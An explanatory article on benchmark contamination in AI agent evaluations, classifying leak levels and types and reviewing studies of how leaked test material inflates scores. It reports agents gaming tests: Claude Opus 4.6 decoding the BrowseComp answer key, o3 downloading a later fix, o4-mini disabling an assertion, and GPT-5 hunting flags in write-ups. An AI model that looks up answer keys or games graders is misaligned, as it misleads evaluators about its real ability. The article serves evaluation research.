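# Levels of benchmark contamination and their effect on the validity of agent evaluations

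## What a benchmark score claims and how leaked test material undermines it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Benchmark contamination occurs when a system reaches a good score through information about the test instead of through the ability the test was designed to measure. With early large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it), the worry was mostly that test material had been in the training data. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web search or a command line, to work on a task over many steps, so it can also come across test material during the test.

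### Items, harnesses and trajectories

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and each item has a label, the answer or reference solution that the designers use for scoring. In one item from HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one document, a system must name the member of the Hells Angels motorcycle club who stabbed and beat a concertgoer at a counterculture rock concert in the United States in 1969. The label is Alan Passaro. The question doesn't name the concert, so the system first has to identify it as the Altamont festival in California and then find the attacker's name. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) uses this item to illustrate a leak.

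Programming benchmarks have longer items. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported problem and edited the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and dropped any candidate where no test went from failing to passing or where the software would not install or run. That left 2,294 items.

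One item in SWE-bench Verified concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django checked new usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`. In Python this symbol also matches just before a line break at the end of a text, so a username with a stray line break at its end passed the check. The reference solution is the Django developers' repair, which replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, a symbol that matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces this item and explains the scoring. The system under test gets the original problem report and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. It passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the ones that already worked still do.

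The harness is the software that gives an agent its tasks, tools and limits, and collects its output. For the Hells Angels question, it might provide a search engine and a page reader; for the Django bug, it might provide a copy of the code and a command line. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the items, from the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent by handling its tool calls. A published score measures the model and its agent harness together, so two scores for the same model can come from systems with quite different web access.

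Inside the harness the agent works in a loop of reasoning, action and observation. The full record of that loop on one item is the trajectory, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write in roughly this form:

*H* = { *q*, (τ₀, *a*₀, *o*₀), (τ₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, (τₙ, *a*ₙ) }

Here *q* is the question, τ a piece of reasoning, *a* an action and *o* the observation it returns. The last action, *a*ₙ, is the answer. On the Hells Angels question, an agent might reason that the concert is probably Altamont, search for it, receive a list of links with snippets, visit one, read the page and answer. On the Django bug, it might open the file with the username check, try a name that ends in a line break, see the check accept it, edit the pattern and submit the change.

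The model chooses each reasoning step and action based on everything in the record so far, so one bad observation can affect every later step. If the second page an agent opens contains the question and its answer, the answer stays in the record, and none of the remaining steps requires the reasoning that the item's designers intended.

### From a score to a claim

A benchmark score records the share of items a system got right, but people usually take it as evidence of a broader ability. That ability is called the construct, and validity is how well the score supports the claim about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks this reasoning into parts, using the mathematics benchmark GSM8K as an example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.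 The items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of problems that could have served equally well. Anyone who moves from "92% on these problems" to "good at mathematical reasoning" assumes that the sample represents the rest.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers claimed.

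Contamination makes a benchmark's items a biased sample of the problems they are meant to represent. Imagine a benchmark of 100 equally hard items and two agents that both score 92%. The first worked out all its answers. The second copied the labels of 60 items from the web and solved 32 of the other 40 by itself. Its real success rate is 80%, so it would have solved about 48 of the 60 leaked items anyway, and the leak added 12 correct answers. On fresh problems, the first agent should fail about 8 times in 100 and the second about 20 times, a difference that someone choosing between them by score would not see.

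The 12-point gap is the inflation, meaning the difference between the reported score and the score the same system would have had without the leak. It is much smaller than the share of leaked items because a leak changes the result only where the system would otherwise have failed. The same pattern appeared on a small scale when Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the open web. Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the system had reached in unintended ways, blocked the leaks, and ran those questions again. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to the model's system card (the technical report published with it).

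Evaluators usually have to estimate inflation because it depends on the score the agent would have gotten without the leak. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), which studied leaks through training data, proposed judging a contamination test by whether the items it marks give the model an undue advantage. Its measure, the estimated performance gain, is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items marked clean. For the second agent above, this is 92 − 80 = 12, which equals the true inflation only because the leaked items were exactly as hard as the rest. If they had been harder or easier, the result would have combined the effect of the leak with the difference in difficulty.

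Comparisons between models also become less reliable. *Background*, a page on cheating in evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep closer to the intent of their instructions. A model that ignores an answer key can rank below a weaker one that reads it.

A better scoring program will not solve this. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split the validity of an agent test into two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability, and outcome validity requires that a positive result really indicates success. Contamination breaks the "only if" and can leave outcome validity untouched: a copied Django repair does fix the bug, and every test passes for good reason. (Grader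 gaming, which means exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, is a separate failure.)

### Reading a source and reading the answer key

Whether a piece of information contaminates a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a test is meant to measure web research, an agent that answers the Hells Angels question from an encyclopedia article about Altamont has done the intended task. But Dammu sent benchmark questions word for word to a search engine and found that a research paper containing this question and its answer was also accessible. An agent that copies the answer from that paper is using leaked test material. In both cases the agent searches, reads a document and answers "Alan Passaro", so an evaluator cannot tell from the answer alone which source the agent used.

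*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gave the first definition of contamination through search. It counts retrieved material as a leak if the material holds clues to the answer because it derives from the evaluation set. This works for the Hells Angels pages, where the research paper is a leak and the encyclopedia article is not. It works less well for the Django bug, because the benchmark derives from the repair. Any later release of Django contains the repair without deriving from a benchmark, so it would not count as a leak.

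NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* uses a broader term, solution contamination, that covers this case. CAISI is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Solution contamination occurs when an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluators intended and beyond what the real setting would offer. For example, an engineer who meets the username bug for the first time can read Python's documentation on patterns but cannot copy a fix that nobody has written yet.

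In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that subverts the measurement. This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the agent's, so an agent can cheat without meaning to. For example, an agent that nobody told to stay off the web, and that opens the top search result as any user would, can still end up with a contaminated score.

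Whether an act counts as a leak or a skill therefore also depends on the claim being made. Someone who runs a website and wants the username bug gone should install the newer Django. If the claim were that an agent can remove known faults from a website, finding that release would be a good solution. But people usually read a SWE-bench score as evidence that an agent can repair code, and under that claim finding it is a leak, because the release already contains the fix the agent is supposed to write.

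One of Dammu's examples is more debatable. A question in the FreshQA benchmark asks for the shortest war in history, and Dammu lists an Encyclopaedia Britannica page about the Anglo-Zanzibar War, found in a public collection of web text, as a source of contamination. That label fits if the question is meant to test whether a model can gather evidence during the test, because a model that already knows the answer has not shown that it can. But if the question is meant to test general knowledge, learning a fact from an encyclopedia is how one acquires that knowledge, and "contamination" seems the wrong word. Bean and colleagues offer useful advice for such cases. They suggest that when a term has no agreed definition, designers can also state what it excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

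### Before the run and during it

Test information can reach an agent during training or during the test itself. In training-time contamination, the model's training data included the test items or close copies of them. OpenAI compares this to showing the problems and solutions before an exam to students who, even if they don't memorise the answers, will do better than students who never saw them. In run-time contamination, the agent gets the information during the test, from the web or from its working environment. Search-time contamination is run-time contamination that occurs through web search.

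Training-time contamination is fixed once training ends, so every run of the model has the same exposure, and the trajectory rarely shows where the model learned something. Run-time contamination can differ between runs. The same agent may find a leaked page in one run and miss it in the next because it worded its query differently, and it cannot reach the page at all if the harness blocks web access. When the agent does find a leaked page, a harness that keeps full trajectories records the query, the page and the model's next step.

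A new benchmark is not automatically clean, because an agent may be able to find the solutions online during the test. Jimenez and colleagues noted that their method could keep supplying new items, so that evaluators could test a model on problems from after its training date and be sure that the solutions were not in its training data. This protects only against contamination through training. Suppose a model's training data end in January. A user reports a bug in March, the project repairs it in April, and a benchmark includes the bug and its repair in May. The model cannot have learned the repair in training, but an agent that uses the model in June with web access can download it. NIST also notes that solution contamination can occur even when the benchmark data postdate the model's release.

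Old benchmarks keep leaking in new places. HotPotQA dates from 2018, but the research paper that prints the Hells Angels item appeared in May 2025. A model trained before then could not have learned from the paper, but an agent running on that model today could open it.

### What agents can reach

A model that answers a prompt from memory can use only the leaked material it retained from training, unless the evaluators put the answer in the prompt. Agent evaluations, as Hamin and Edelman describe them, test whether a model can use tools over many turns to solve complex problems, and those tools can also reach places where the labels are stored.

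Search is the obvious way for an agent to find leaked test material, because it leads to the same public web that hosts the benchmarks, copies of them and papers about them. Designers of a web-research test cannot simply remove the search tool, because they want to measure searching. As Dammu notes, tool access can reproduce the conditions of real use and also let the agent bypass the test.

Code execution is harder to restrict, because a command line can fetch web pages even where the harness offers no search tool, and it can read any files the evaluators left in the environment. In some of its programming tests, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the software packages the tasks needed, but this also gave them access to newer versions of the code under repair. Zhu and colleagues describe another case in KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics processors.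 The test setup did not clear the correct results from the processor's memory, so an agent's program could obtain them by reading outside its allotted area.

Longer runs also give an agent more chances to find leaked material. Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, a web-research agent whose full trajectories they could inspect, on six medical benchmarks. It took the fewest turns on the medical part of MMLU, a general exam benchmark, where it averaged 6.2 per question. On MedMCQA, a large collection of medical exam questions, it averaged 15.9. If every turn carried an independent 1% chance of finding leaked material, the risk would be about 6% over six turns and about 15% over sixteen. Real turns are not independent, and an agent that is stuck tends to keep searching, so it may well have the most chances to find leaked material on the questions it finds hardest. That material can range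 from the benchmark's name, to the wording or source of the question, to the question with its answer.

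## Assigning a leak to a level

Wang and colleagues sort leaked material into three levels of increasing severity. In benchmark metadata leakage, a search returns URLs that reveal the benchmark's name, host or item identifiers, but the agent has not yet read a question or answer. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's exact wording, or the specific source behind it, without the answer label. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question together with its label.

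### Three levels and the steps where they occur

Wang and colleagues place metadata leakage at the search step, when the agent receives a list of URLs and snippets. They place the two more severe levels at the visit step, when the agent opens a page.

Suppose an agent pastes the Hells Angels question into a search engine, and the results include a HotPotQA page on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. This is metadata leakage. If the agent opens the page and finds the question but no answer, the leak rises to question context. If it later opens the research paper that prints the question with its answer, Alan Passaro, the leak rises to explicit answer.

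Each level describes a step rather than a whole question, so one trajectory can contain all three levels. This happened in 183 of the 2,089 MedMCQA questions that Wang and colleagues tested. An evaluator who needs one label per item can use the most severe level, but should also record the turn at which each leak occurred, because a page the agent opened after settling on an answer does not explain how it got that answer.

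Wang and colleagues describe metadata leakage in one place as search behaviour aimed at benchmark material, and in another as a property of the addresses returned. The second description is easier to apply, because a query not aimed at the benchmark can still return a dataset page. A context or answer leak can also occur without an earlier metadata leak, although their analysis assumes that one always comes first. A page with an ordinary address can contain a benchmark question, and a search snippet can show an answer before the agent opens anything. In both cases, the text that entered the trajectory is a better guide to the level than the address or the tool.

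Question-context leakage also covers both pages that only repeat the question and the article behind the question. A repeated question helps little, since the agent already has it, but the article may contain the answer. It makes sense to note which of the two the agent found.

Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the retrieved pages contained explicit answers. Their instructions required a page to contain long stretches of the original question word for word and to pair that question with the correct answer. A similar practice question with a different patient age or laboratory value does not count. Neither does the exact question without an answer, or a clinical guideline from which the agent could work out the answer.

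### What the scale refined

Han and colleagues defined search-time contamination by what a page contains, but their detector checked only URLs. It marked an item as contaminated if any retrieved URL contained "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name, such as "gpqa", or "hle" for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert-written questions. The detector would also match a Hugging Face dataset with "athlete" in its URL, because that word contains "hle", and would miss a blog that printed the exam's answers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is narrow.

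Wang and colleagues object that this method misses forums, question banks and educational websites, and that a dataset page may hide its labels or keep them in a separate file. On their scale, a matching address establishes only metadata leakage. But their detector for that level is cruder than their definition of it. It flags any address that is on the code-sharing site GitHub or contains the word "test". A programming agent would trigger it constantly during normal work.

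Researchers had already ranked leaks by severity when training data was the only concern. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguished three types. In guideline contamination, the model was trained on the instructions given to the human annotators, which often include worked examples. In raw text contamination, it was trained on the original unlabelled text, such as the Wikipedia articles a dataset was built from. In annotation contamination, it was trained on the labels, and if those labels are for test items, Sainz and colleagues consider the experiment completely invalid.

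Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, proposed four levels, from mildest to most severe:

- Semantic: the training data include content on the same topic as the benchmark or from the same source.
- Information: they include facts about the benchmark, such as its metadata, reviews of it, or how often each label occurs.
- Data: they include the test items without labels.
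- Label: they include the items with their labels.

Xu and colleagues also observed that the milder levels are harder to detect and prevent. A program can search for the text of a question and its answer, but no such search finds every document on the same subject.

The semantic level shows how far a definition of contamination can stretch. *DCR* (2025), which uses the same four levels, expresses it as a condition on a training document *d* and a benchmark item *b*:

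Sim(*d*, *b*) ≥ θ

Here Sim measures how close the two are in meaning, and θ is a threshold the evaluator picks. In the example given there, the benchmark includes the statement that Donald Trump is the 47th US president, and the training data include the statement that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. The two statements share almost no words, but someone who knows the second can infer the first. By this standard, much ordinary knowledge about the world would count as contamination, so the label is of little use unless the test should exclude that knowledge.

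The order of the levels also differs. Xu and colleagues rank material from the benchmark's source below metadata, while Wang and colleagues rank it above. This may be because metadata helps more when it is learned in training than when it is found in a search. A model that learned in training how often each label occurs can use those frequencies to guess on every item. An agent that sees a benchmark's name in a list of search results learns nothing about the item it is working on, although it may now know where to look.

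Some researchers do not count the middle levels of these scales as contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count only leaks that give a signal about the correct label of at least one test item. They generally exclude training on test questions without labels, even though they expect it to improve the score. Read strictly, their rule would also exclude a web page that only repeats a question, but would include a source article that reveals the answer.

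### Sorting leaks by the remedy they defeat

A severity level shows how much leaked, but not what would have stopped the leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) instead sorts leaks into five types, according to which remedy fails against them. The type depends on whether the information arrived in training or during the run and, if it arrived in training, what it was about.

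| Type | What reached the system | What closes the leak | A remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any wording or language | Keeping the test private | |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Tracking sources; writing items that combine several sources | Keeping the test private |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Asking only about matters still open at the end of the model's training data | Tracking sources |
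| Distributional | A pattern that the item shares with many others | Changing names and numbers, or generating fresh items | Writing new items on the old template |
| Acquired | The answer, obtained during the run | Cleaning and isolating the environment; reviewing trajectories | Every remedy aimed at training data |

As the table shows, keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination. If a hospital writes a confidential benchmark from published case reports, a model trained on those reports can recall the diagnoses even if no question leaks. Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Privacy would have prevented exposure to a paraphrased or translated test question, so that leak is direct. The model would still have seen the published case reports, so that leak is derivative.

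Temporal contamination affects prediction questions whose outcomes are already known. For example, a model can recall which gene causes a disease, instead of predicting it, if its training data include the gene's later discovery. This can happen even if the question is new and shares no text with the training data.

In distributional contamination, the test items contain new facts but follow a familiar template. Models that do well on new word problems often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues give no fixed threshold for this type, but they ask evaluators to choose such changes before scoring and report the difference in scores between the original and altered items. A difference larger than chance would explain is evidence of distributional contamination but not proof. This type also resembles a different problem,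 in which the benchmark never measured the intended ability.

The acquired type covers run-time contamination and is divided into sub-levels by where the answer was. At the environmental sub-level, the answer is already inside the test environment, for example in a project's version history or a leftover file. NIST reports that agents working on Cybench, a set of security challenges in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag, discovered a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. At the retrieval sub-level, the agent finds the benchmark and its labels on the open web. A further sub-level covers agents that breach the test environment's isolation. Angulo and colleagues cite a single disclosed incident of this kind.

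A leak is acquired if the agent gets the information during the test, regardless of where it was stored. If an evaluator builds a search index in January and an agent queries it during a test in June, any answer the agent finds there is acquired. The same benchmark can therefore have acquired contamination in one run and not in another. Designers can check their items for direct contamination before release, but they cannot guarantee that someone else's harness will keep an agent from finding the answers.

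The two schemes work best together. The acquired sub-levels record the route a leak took, and Wang and colleagues' levels record how much information it carried. Wang and colleagues designed their levels for web search, but they also suit files in the environment. For example, the stray Cybench string is an explicit answer that leaked through the environment.

Leakage through the harness is hard to classify. In such a leak, the evaluators' own software puts a reference answer or a test item into the agent's prompt or examples. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, treat this as a separate channel from training and retrieval. Angulo and colleagues assign anything that arrives during the run to the acquired type, but they also describe that type as active acquisition by the model, and an agent that reads an answer in its own prompt has not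 actively acquired it. A separate entry for this route is useful because the repair is to fix the harness rather than restrict the agent.

### Learning the answer or exploiting the scorer

Angulo and colleagues classify a case as contamination if the agent's action changed what the agent knew about the answer, and as grader gaming if it changed what the scorer does with an answer already fixed. The distinction determines the remedy, since cutting off web access does not correct a weak scoring program.

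Two programming runs that NIST describes show the difference between contamination and grader gaming. OpenAI's o3 had to repair a function in a software library, and it downloaded the latest version of that function from GitHub. This is contamination because o3 obtained someone else's solution to the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered an assertion, a check that stops a program when something is wrong. It disabled the assertion instead of removing the cause, and its submission passed. This is grader gaming because o4-mini obtained no information about the accepted repair.

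The o4-mini case also shows that the second half of the test is too narrow. The model submitted code that passed the tests without making a real repair, and it did this without touching the scorer. NIST's definition covers this case because it includes any solution that scores highly without solving the intended task. Evaluators can use the question about knowledge to identify contamination and NIST's definition to identify grader gaming.

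An agent can learn about the answer and exploit the scorer in the same run. For example, it might find the hidden tests, read the expected outputs, and write a program that only returns those outputs. An evaluator who records only one of these problems will leave the other unfixed.

The terms for this distinction are not settled. Angulo and colleagues note that OpenAI has classified web searches for benchmark solutions as "reward hacking", a term that usually refers to exploiting loopholes in a training task. Angulo and colleagues' scheme places such searches in the retrieval sub-level, where the remedy is isolation.

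### Where independent coders disagree

A classification is useful only if different people apply it the same way. Angulo and colleagues gave two coders from outside their team a manual and a set of technical reports and benchmark papers. For one evaluation per document, the coders recorded whether the document described controls for each type of contamination fully, partly or not at all, or whether that type could not apply. This tested how well the coders could apply the categories to published descriptions, which is not quite the same as sorting actual leaks.

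In the main comparison, which covered 29 documents, the coders chose the same code for the acquired type 55% of the time. Two people who guess will also agree now and then, so researchers usually correct for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Angulo and colleagues report two such measures, weighted kappa and Gwet's AC2, which give partial credit for near misses and estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when almost every document gets the same code. For derivative contamination, which hardly any document addressed, the coders agreed 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 and AC2 was 0.89.

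Rarity does not explain the low agreement on the acquired type. Kappa was 0.24 and AC2 was 0.50, below the threshold of 0.6 that Angulo and colleagues had set in advance. Partway through, one coder asked whether the type covered only internet access. Both coders were told that it covers anything outside the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), including a search index, a file system or a tool call. Both then changed how they coded but still did not converge.

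Eighteen disagreements remained. Eight concerned what a document stated, and the other ten concerned whether the acquired type applied at all. For example, one coder marked it as inapplicable to several agent evaluations in which a code repository clearly gave the agent a way to reach information. An author of the paper settled the disputes and found that the agent had such a route in all ten cases. Most of the disagreements arose in deciding whether the type applied, a step that can be fixed, but one pair of coders is too few to tell whether the category is unclear or these two people read it differently.

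Angulo and colleagues have since replaced the explanation with a rule. The environmental sub-level applies if the run has a persistent environment, and the retrieval sub-level applies if the system can reach a network. If the system can reach nothing outside its weights, the whole type does not apply. They have not yet tested whether the rule improves agreement.

Yang and colleagues had a related difficulty when two of them independently assessed nine setups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents on several benchmarks. The two agreed on all nine labels for exposure through training, but on only six for retrieval and six for harness leakage. They agreed on whether a leak had actually happened, and by which channel, in only four of the nine cases.

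Unlike the others, that last judgement needs a confirmed incident, because an open channel shows only that an agent could have reached the answers, not that a leak occurred. After settling their disagreements, Yang and colleagues could not declare any of the 27 channels closed, but they confirmed incidents in only four setups, all through the harness. They also did not carry evidence from one agent to another. Records showed 29 visits by one agent to copies of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, but the audited setup used a different agent, so they left its entry as unknown.

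### A set of questions and six cases

These disagreements suggest an order of work. An evaluator should settle what the agent could reach before arguing about how severe a leak was.

1. What could the agent reach during the run besides its own weights? List the prompt, the files, the tools and the network. If none of them could hold test information, any leak must have come through training, and the four training-time types apply.
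2. Did test information actually reach the agent in this run? If the trajectory does not show it, record an open channel and assign no level.
3. Did the agent learn something about the answer? If it only exploited the scoring, record grader gaming.
4. Does the claim about the score rule this information out? If a person with the claimed ability could properly use it in the real setting, it is not a leak.
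5. How much did the information reveal? Assign metadata, question context or explicit answer, and record the route and the turn.

The table applies these questions to six cases.

| What the agent did | Route | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Received a search result named after the benchmark and did not open it | Web | Benchmark metadata leakage |
| Found a security challenge's flag in an online write-up and submitted it | Web | Explicit answer leakage |
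| Opened the published case report behind a medical question | Web | Question-context leakage, if the test should measure medical reasoning |
| Opened a forum post with the exact question and a wrong answer | Web | Question-context leakage |
| Read a later change to the code that altered only tests | Environment | Question-context leakage |
| Disabled a failing assertion instead of repairing the bug | None | Grader gaming |

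The write-up comes from NIST's Cybench runs, in which GPT-5 fetched descriptions of solved challenges and searched them for text formatted like a flag. A write-up may not repeat the challenge's instructions word for word, so it might fail the strict rule for medical questions. In a security test, the page only has to clearly concern the same challenge and give its flag.

The case report is harder to place. By Han and colleagues' definition it is not a leak, because the benchmark derives from the report rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues do count it, since the report gives the agent the specific facts behind the question. The classification has to depend on what the evaluation claims to measure. In a test of literature search, finding the report is the task, but in a test of diagnosis it removes the need to reason from the symptoms. A source that asks the same question as the item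 and states the answer is effectively an explicit answer leak.

The forum post contains the question but not the label, so it ranks below an explicit answer. If a later reply in the thread gives the correct answer, and the agent reads that far, the level rises. Palavalli and colleagues would treat some imperfect answers more severely, because their scheme for training data counts a machine-written summary that stands in for the reference summary as contamination. That makes sense for summaries, where many answers are partly right, but a leaked wrong choice in a multiple-choice test may well lower the agent's score. The level describes only what leaked, so the agent may not have benefited from it.

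The change to the tests is the hardest leak to assign. In one of NIST's runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 searched a project's version history and found a commit (a recorded change to the code) made after the version it was asked to repair. The commit's description mentioned a fix for the formatting of small decimal numbers, but the part that the model saw changed only test files. NIST reports that the model never viewed the accepted solution in any such run. Even so, a test can reveal exactly what output a correct repair must produce. The leak belongs at the question context level because the agent still has to write the repair, though for a simple formatting bug the expected output may be most of what it needs.

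## How web-searching agents exploit each level

A leaked benchmark name contains no answer, so it helps an agent only if the agent then looks for the benchmark, while a leaked labelled answer can help as soon as the agent reads it.

### From the subject to the benchmark

When an agent searches for most of a question's text, the search engine favours pages that contain many of those words. For a published test item, these are likely to include dataset pages and study websites that reprint it. Wang and colleagues watched for sites including Hugging Face, GitHub, and flashcard and exam-preparation services such as Quizlet.

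Such a result reveals to the agent that the question belongs to a test and that a copy of the test may be at this address. The agent can then keep researching the subject or research the test instead.

Some agents look up a benchmark's answers online while being tested on it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to look for shortcuts in 1,634 records of agent runs on three benchmarks, including AssistantBench, which tests agents on multi-step web errands. In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent had found the reference answer in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call this "benchmark lookup" and list it among the ways a score can overstate an agent's ability.

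Metadata leads an agent to answers more often when more answered copies of the benchmark are online. Wang and colleagues counted 1,556 MedMCQA questions for which Tongyi DeepResearch's searches returned metadata, and the agent also reached an explicit answer for 507 of them (33%). On MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark from 2025, it did so for only 23 of 994 (2%). MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums have had years to reprint its questions. These shares do not show how often the agent looked for the benchmark, because the metadata detector also flags many ordinary web addresses.

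### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

The clearest example of an agent switching from answering a question to investigating the benchmark it came from is in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on the 1,266 problems of BrowseComp. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a team of agents led by an orchestrator, which divided up the work and whose only tool was the ability to start sub-agents. The sub-agents could search the web, fetch pages and run code.

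Anthropic flagged 11 answers in March 2026. In two of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the system inferred that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decoded the answer key. The other nine were presumably ordinary leaks, where a sub-agent came across a page that contained the answer.

In one of the two decoding cases, the model began with a long, legitimate search, processing around 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from dozens of platforms in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to examine the question itself, which was so oddly specific that the model suspected someone had made it up for an exam or an AI benchmark. "Maybe this is a question from the GAIA benchmark dataset," it wrote. It also considered that the question might have no answer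 and be a test of whether an AI would admit that.

The model then worked through a list of benchmarks it knew. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually sent sub-agents to look for BrowseComp. BrowseComp's designers had encoded the answers so that an ordinary search would not find them, but the information needed to decode them was also public. The model found this information and wrote a program to decode the answers. When its web tool could not read the first copy of the encoded file, it found another copy and recovered the answers to all 1,266 problems. In one of the two cases, it then confirmed the decoded answer through a normal web search, while in the other it submitted the decoded answer directly.

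The model suspected it was being tested on a benchmark before any search result named one, and this suspicion led to the metadata leak. It probably knew the name GAIA from its training. Hiding dataset pages from the search results would therefore not have prevented the suspicion, though it could have stopped the model from acting on it. The ability to run code also mattered, because an agent with only a search engine and a page reader might have found the encoded file but been unable to read it.

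The confirmed answer also shows how a contaminated trajectory can look like research. The system had failed to find the answer in hundreds of searches, but checking a known answer against the clues in a question is much easier. Someone who read only the end of that record would see an answer supported by proper evidence.

The Decoder reports that, besides the two successes, the model tried the same strategy on 16 other problems and failed, for example because the file was not in text form or a site required a login. In four cases, the model stopped looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable answer, so an agent that looks for the answer key can lose points as well as gain them. Altogether, 18 runs arrived at the same idea independently, about 1.4% of the problems.

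The Decoder gives rates of 0.87% for the team of agents and 0.24% for a single agent directly after describing the 18 runs, which makes them easy to misread as rates for those runs. They correspond to 11 and 3 out of 1,266, the numbers of unintended solutions that Anthropic reports for the team and for its best single-agent run. The rates therefore include every kind of unintended solution, including ordinary leaks, and exclude the 16 failed attempts.

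Teams are plausibly more exposed, because several sub-agents can open more pages than one agent and each can follow a different idea. But 14 cases are too few to be sure. If each case had been equally likely to occur in either set-up, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still happen about 6% of the time. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including their token limits.

### When the source of a question helps

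Question context narrows the search. An agent that has the article a question was based on mostly just needs to read it, because the question's author took the relevant facts from that article. The agent no longer has to work out which facts matter or where to find them.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined runs on Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks. They ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 480 times each, and 494 of those runs passed. A language model audited the passing runs and judged that 331 of them (67%) had scores that overstated the agent's ability. In most of these, the agent had found the paper behind the question and transcribed its solution. The rates for the two models were similar, at 65.0% and 69.7%, which suggests that the weakness lies more in the benchmark than in either model. The true share may be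 higher, because the auditor missed 9 of 38 transcriptions that people had marked in a sample.

With both models, an agent usually passed once it had found the paper. The score therefore partly measured how persistently an agent searched, although the benchmark was meant to test whether it could derive the result. Runs on the same tasks without the source scored 0.447 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. On Wang and colleagues' scale, a source paper counts only as question context, which seems too mild a label for a paper that contains the whole solution.

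The search tool determines which sources an agent can find. When Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial research agents, Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none. They suggest that Valyu visited no such pages because it appears to search curated collections, such as the biomedical literature database PubMed, instead of the general web.

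To test this, they gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts, and found leaks. The paper's main text reports a rate of 78%, but its appendix reports 65 of the 100 questions. By either count, restricting an agent to reputable sources did not protect a benchmark built from those sources.

PubMedQA's research questions are answered yes, no or maybe, with the article's abstract as context. An agent that finds the abstract has therefore found material the designers meant it to have. This matters mainly if the score is supposed to show that the agent can judge a medical question from other evidence.

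### When question context misleads

A page that only repeats the question can waste the agent's turns and lead it to conclude that the answer is nearby. A forum thread may contain a confident wrong answer. A question bank may contain a near copy of the test item with an older patient or a different laboratory value, and the right answer to that version may be wrong for the test item. Even the true source can mislead an agent that reads only a snippet and takes a finding out of context.

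Wang and colleagues found that context leaks alone did not consistently improve accuracy, and they suggest that such leaks give the agent partial or noisy information. The way they sorted the questions could also contribute. If an agent finds a question's wording and later finds its answer, the question moves into the group with explicit leaks. This leaves the context-only group with questions for which the agent found the wording but never a labelled answer, and these may include many that it was struggling with.

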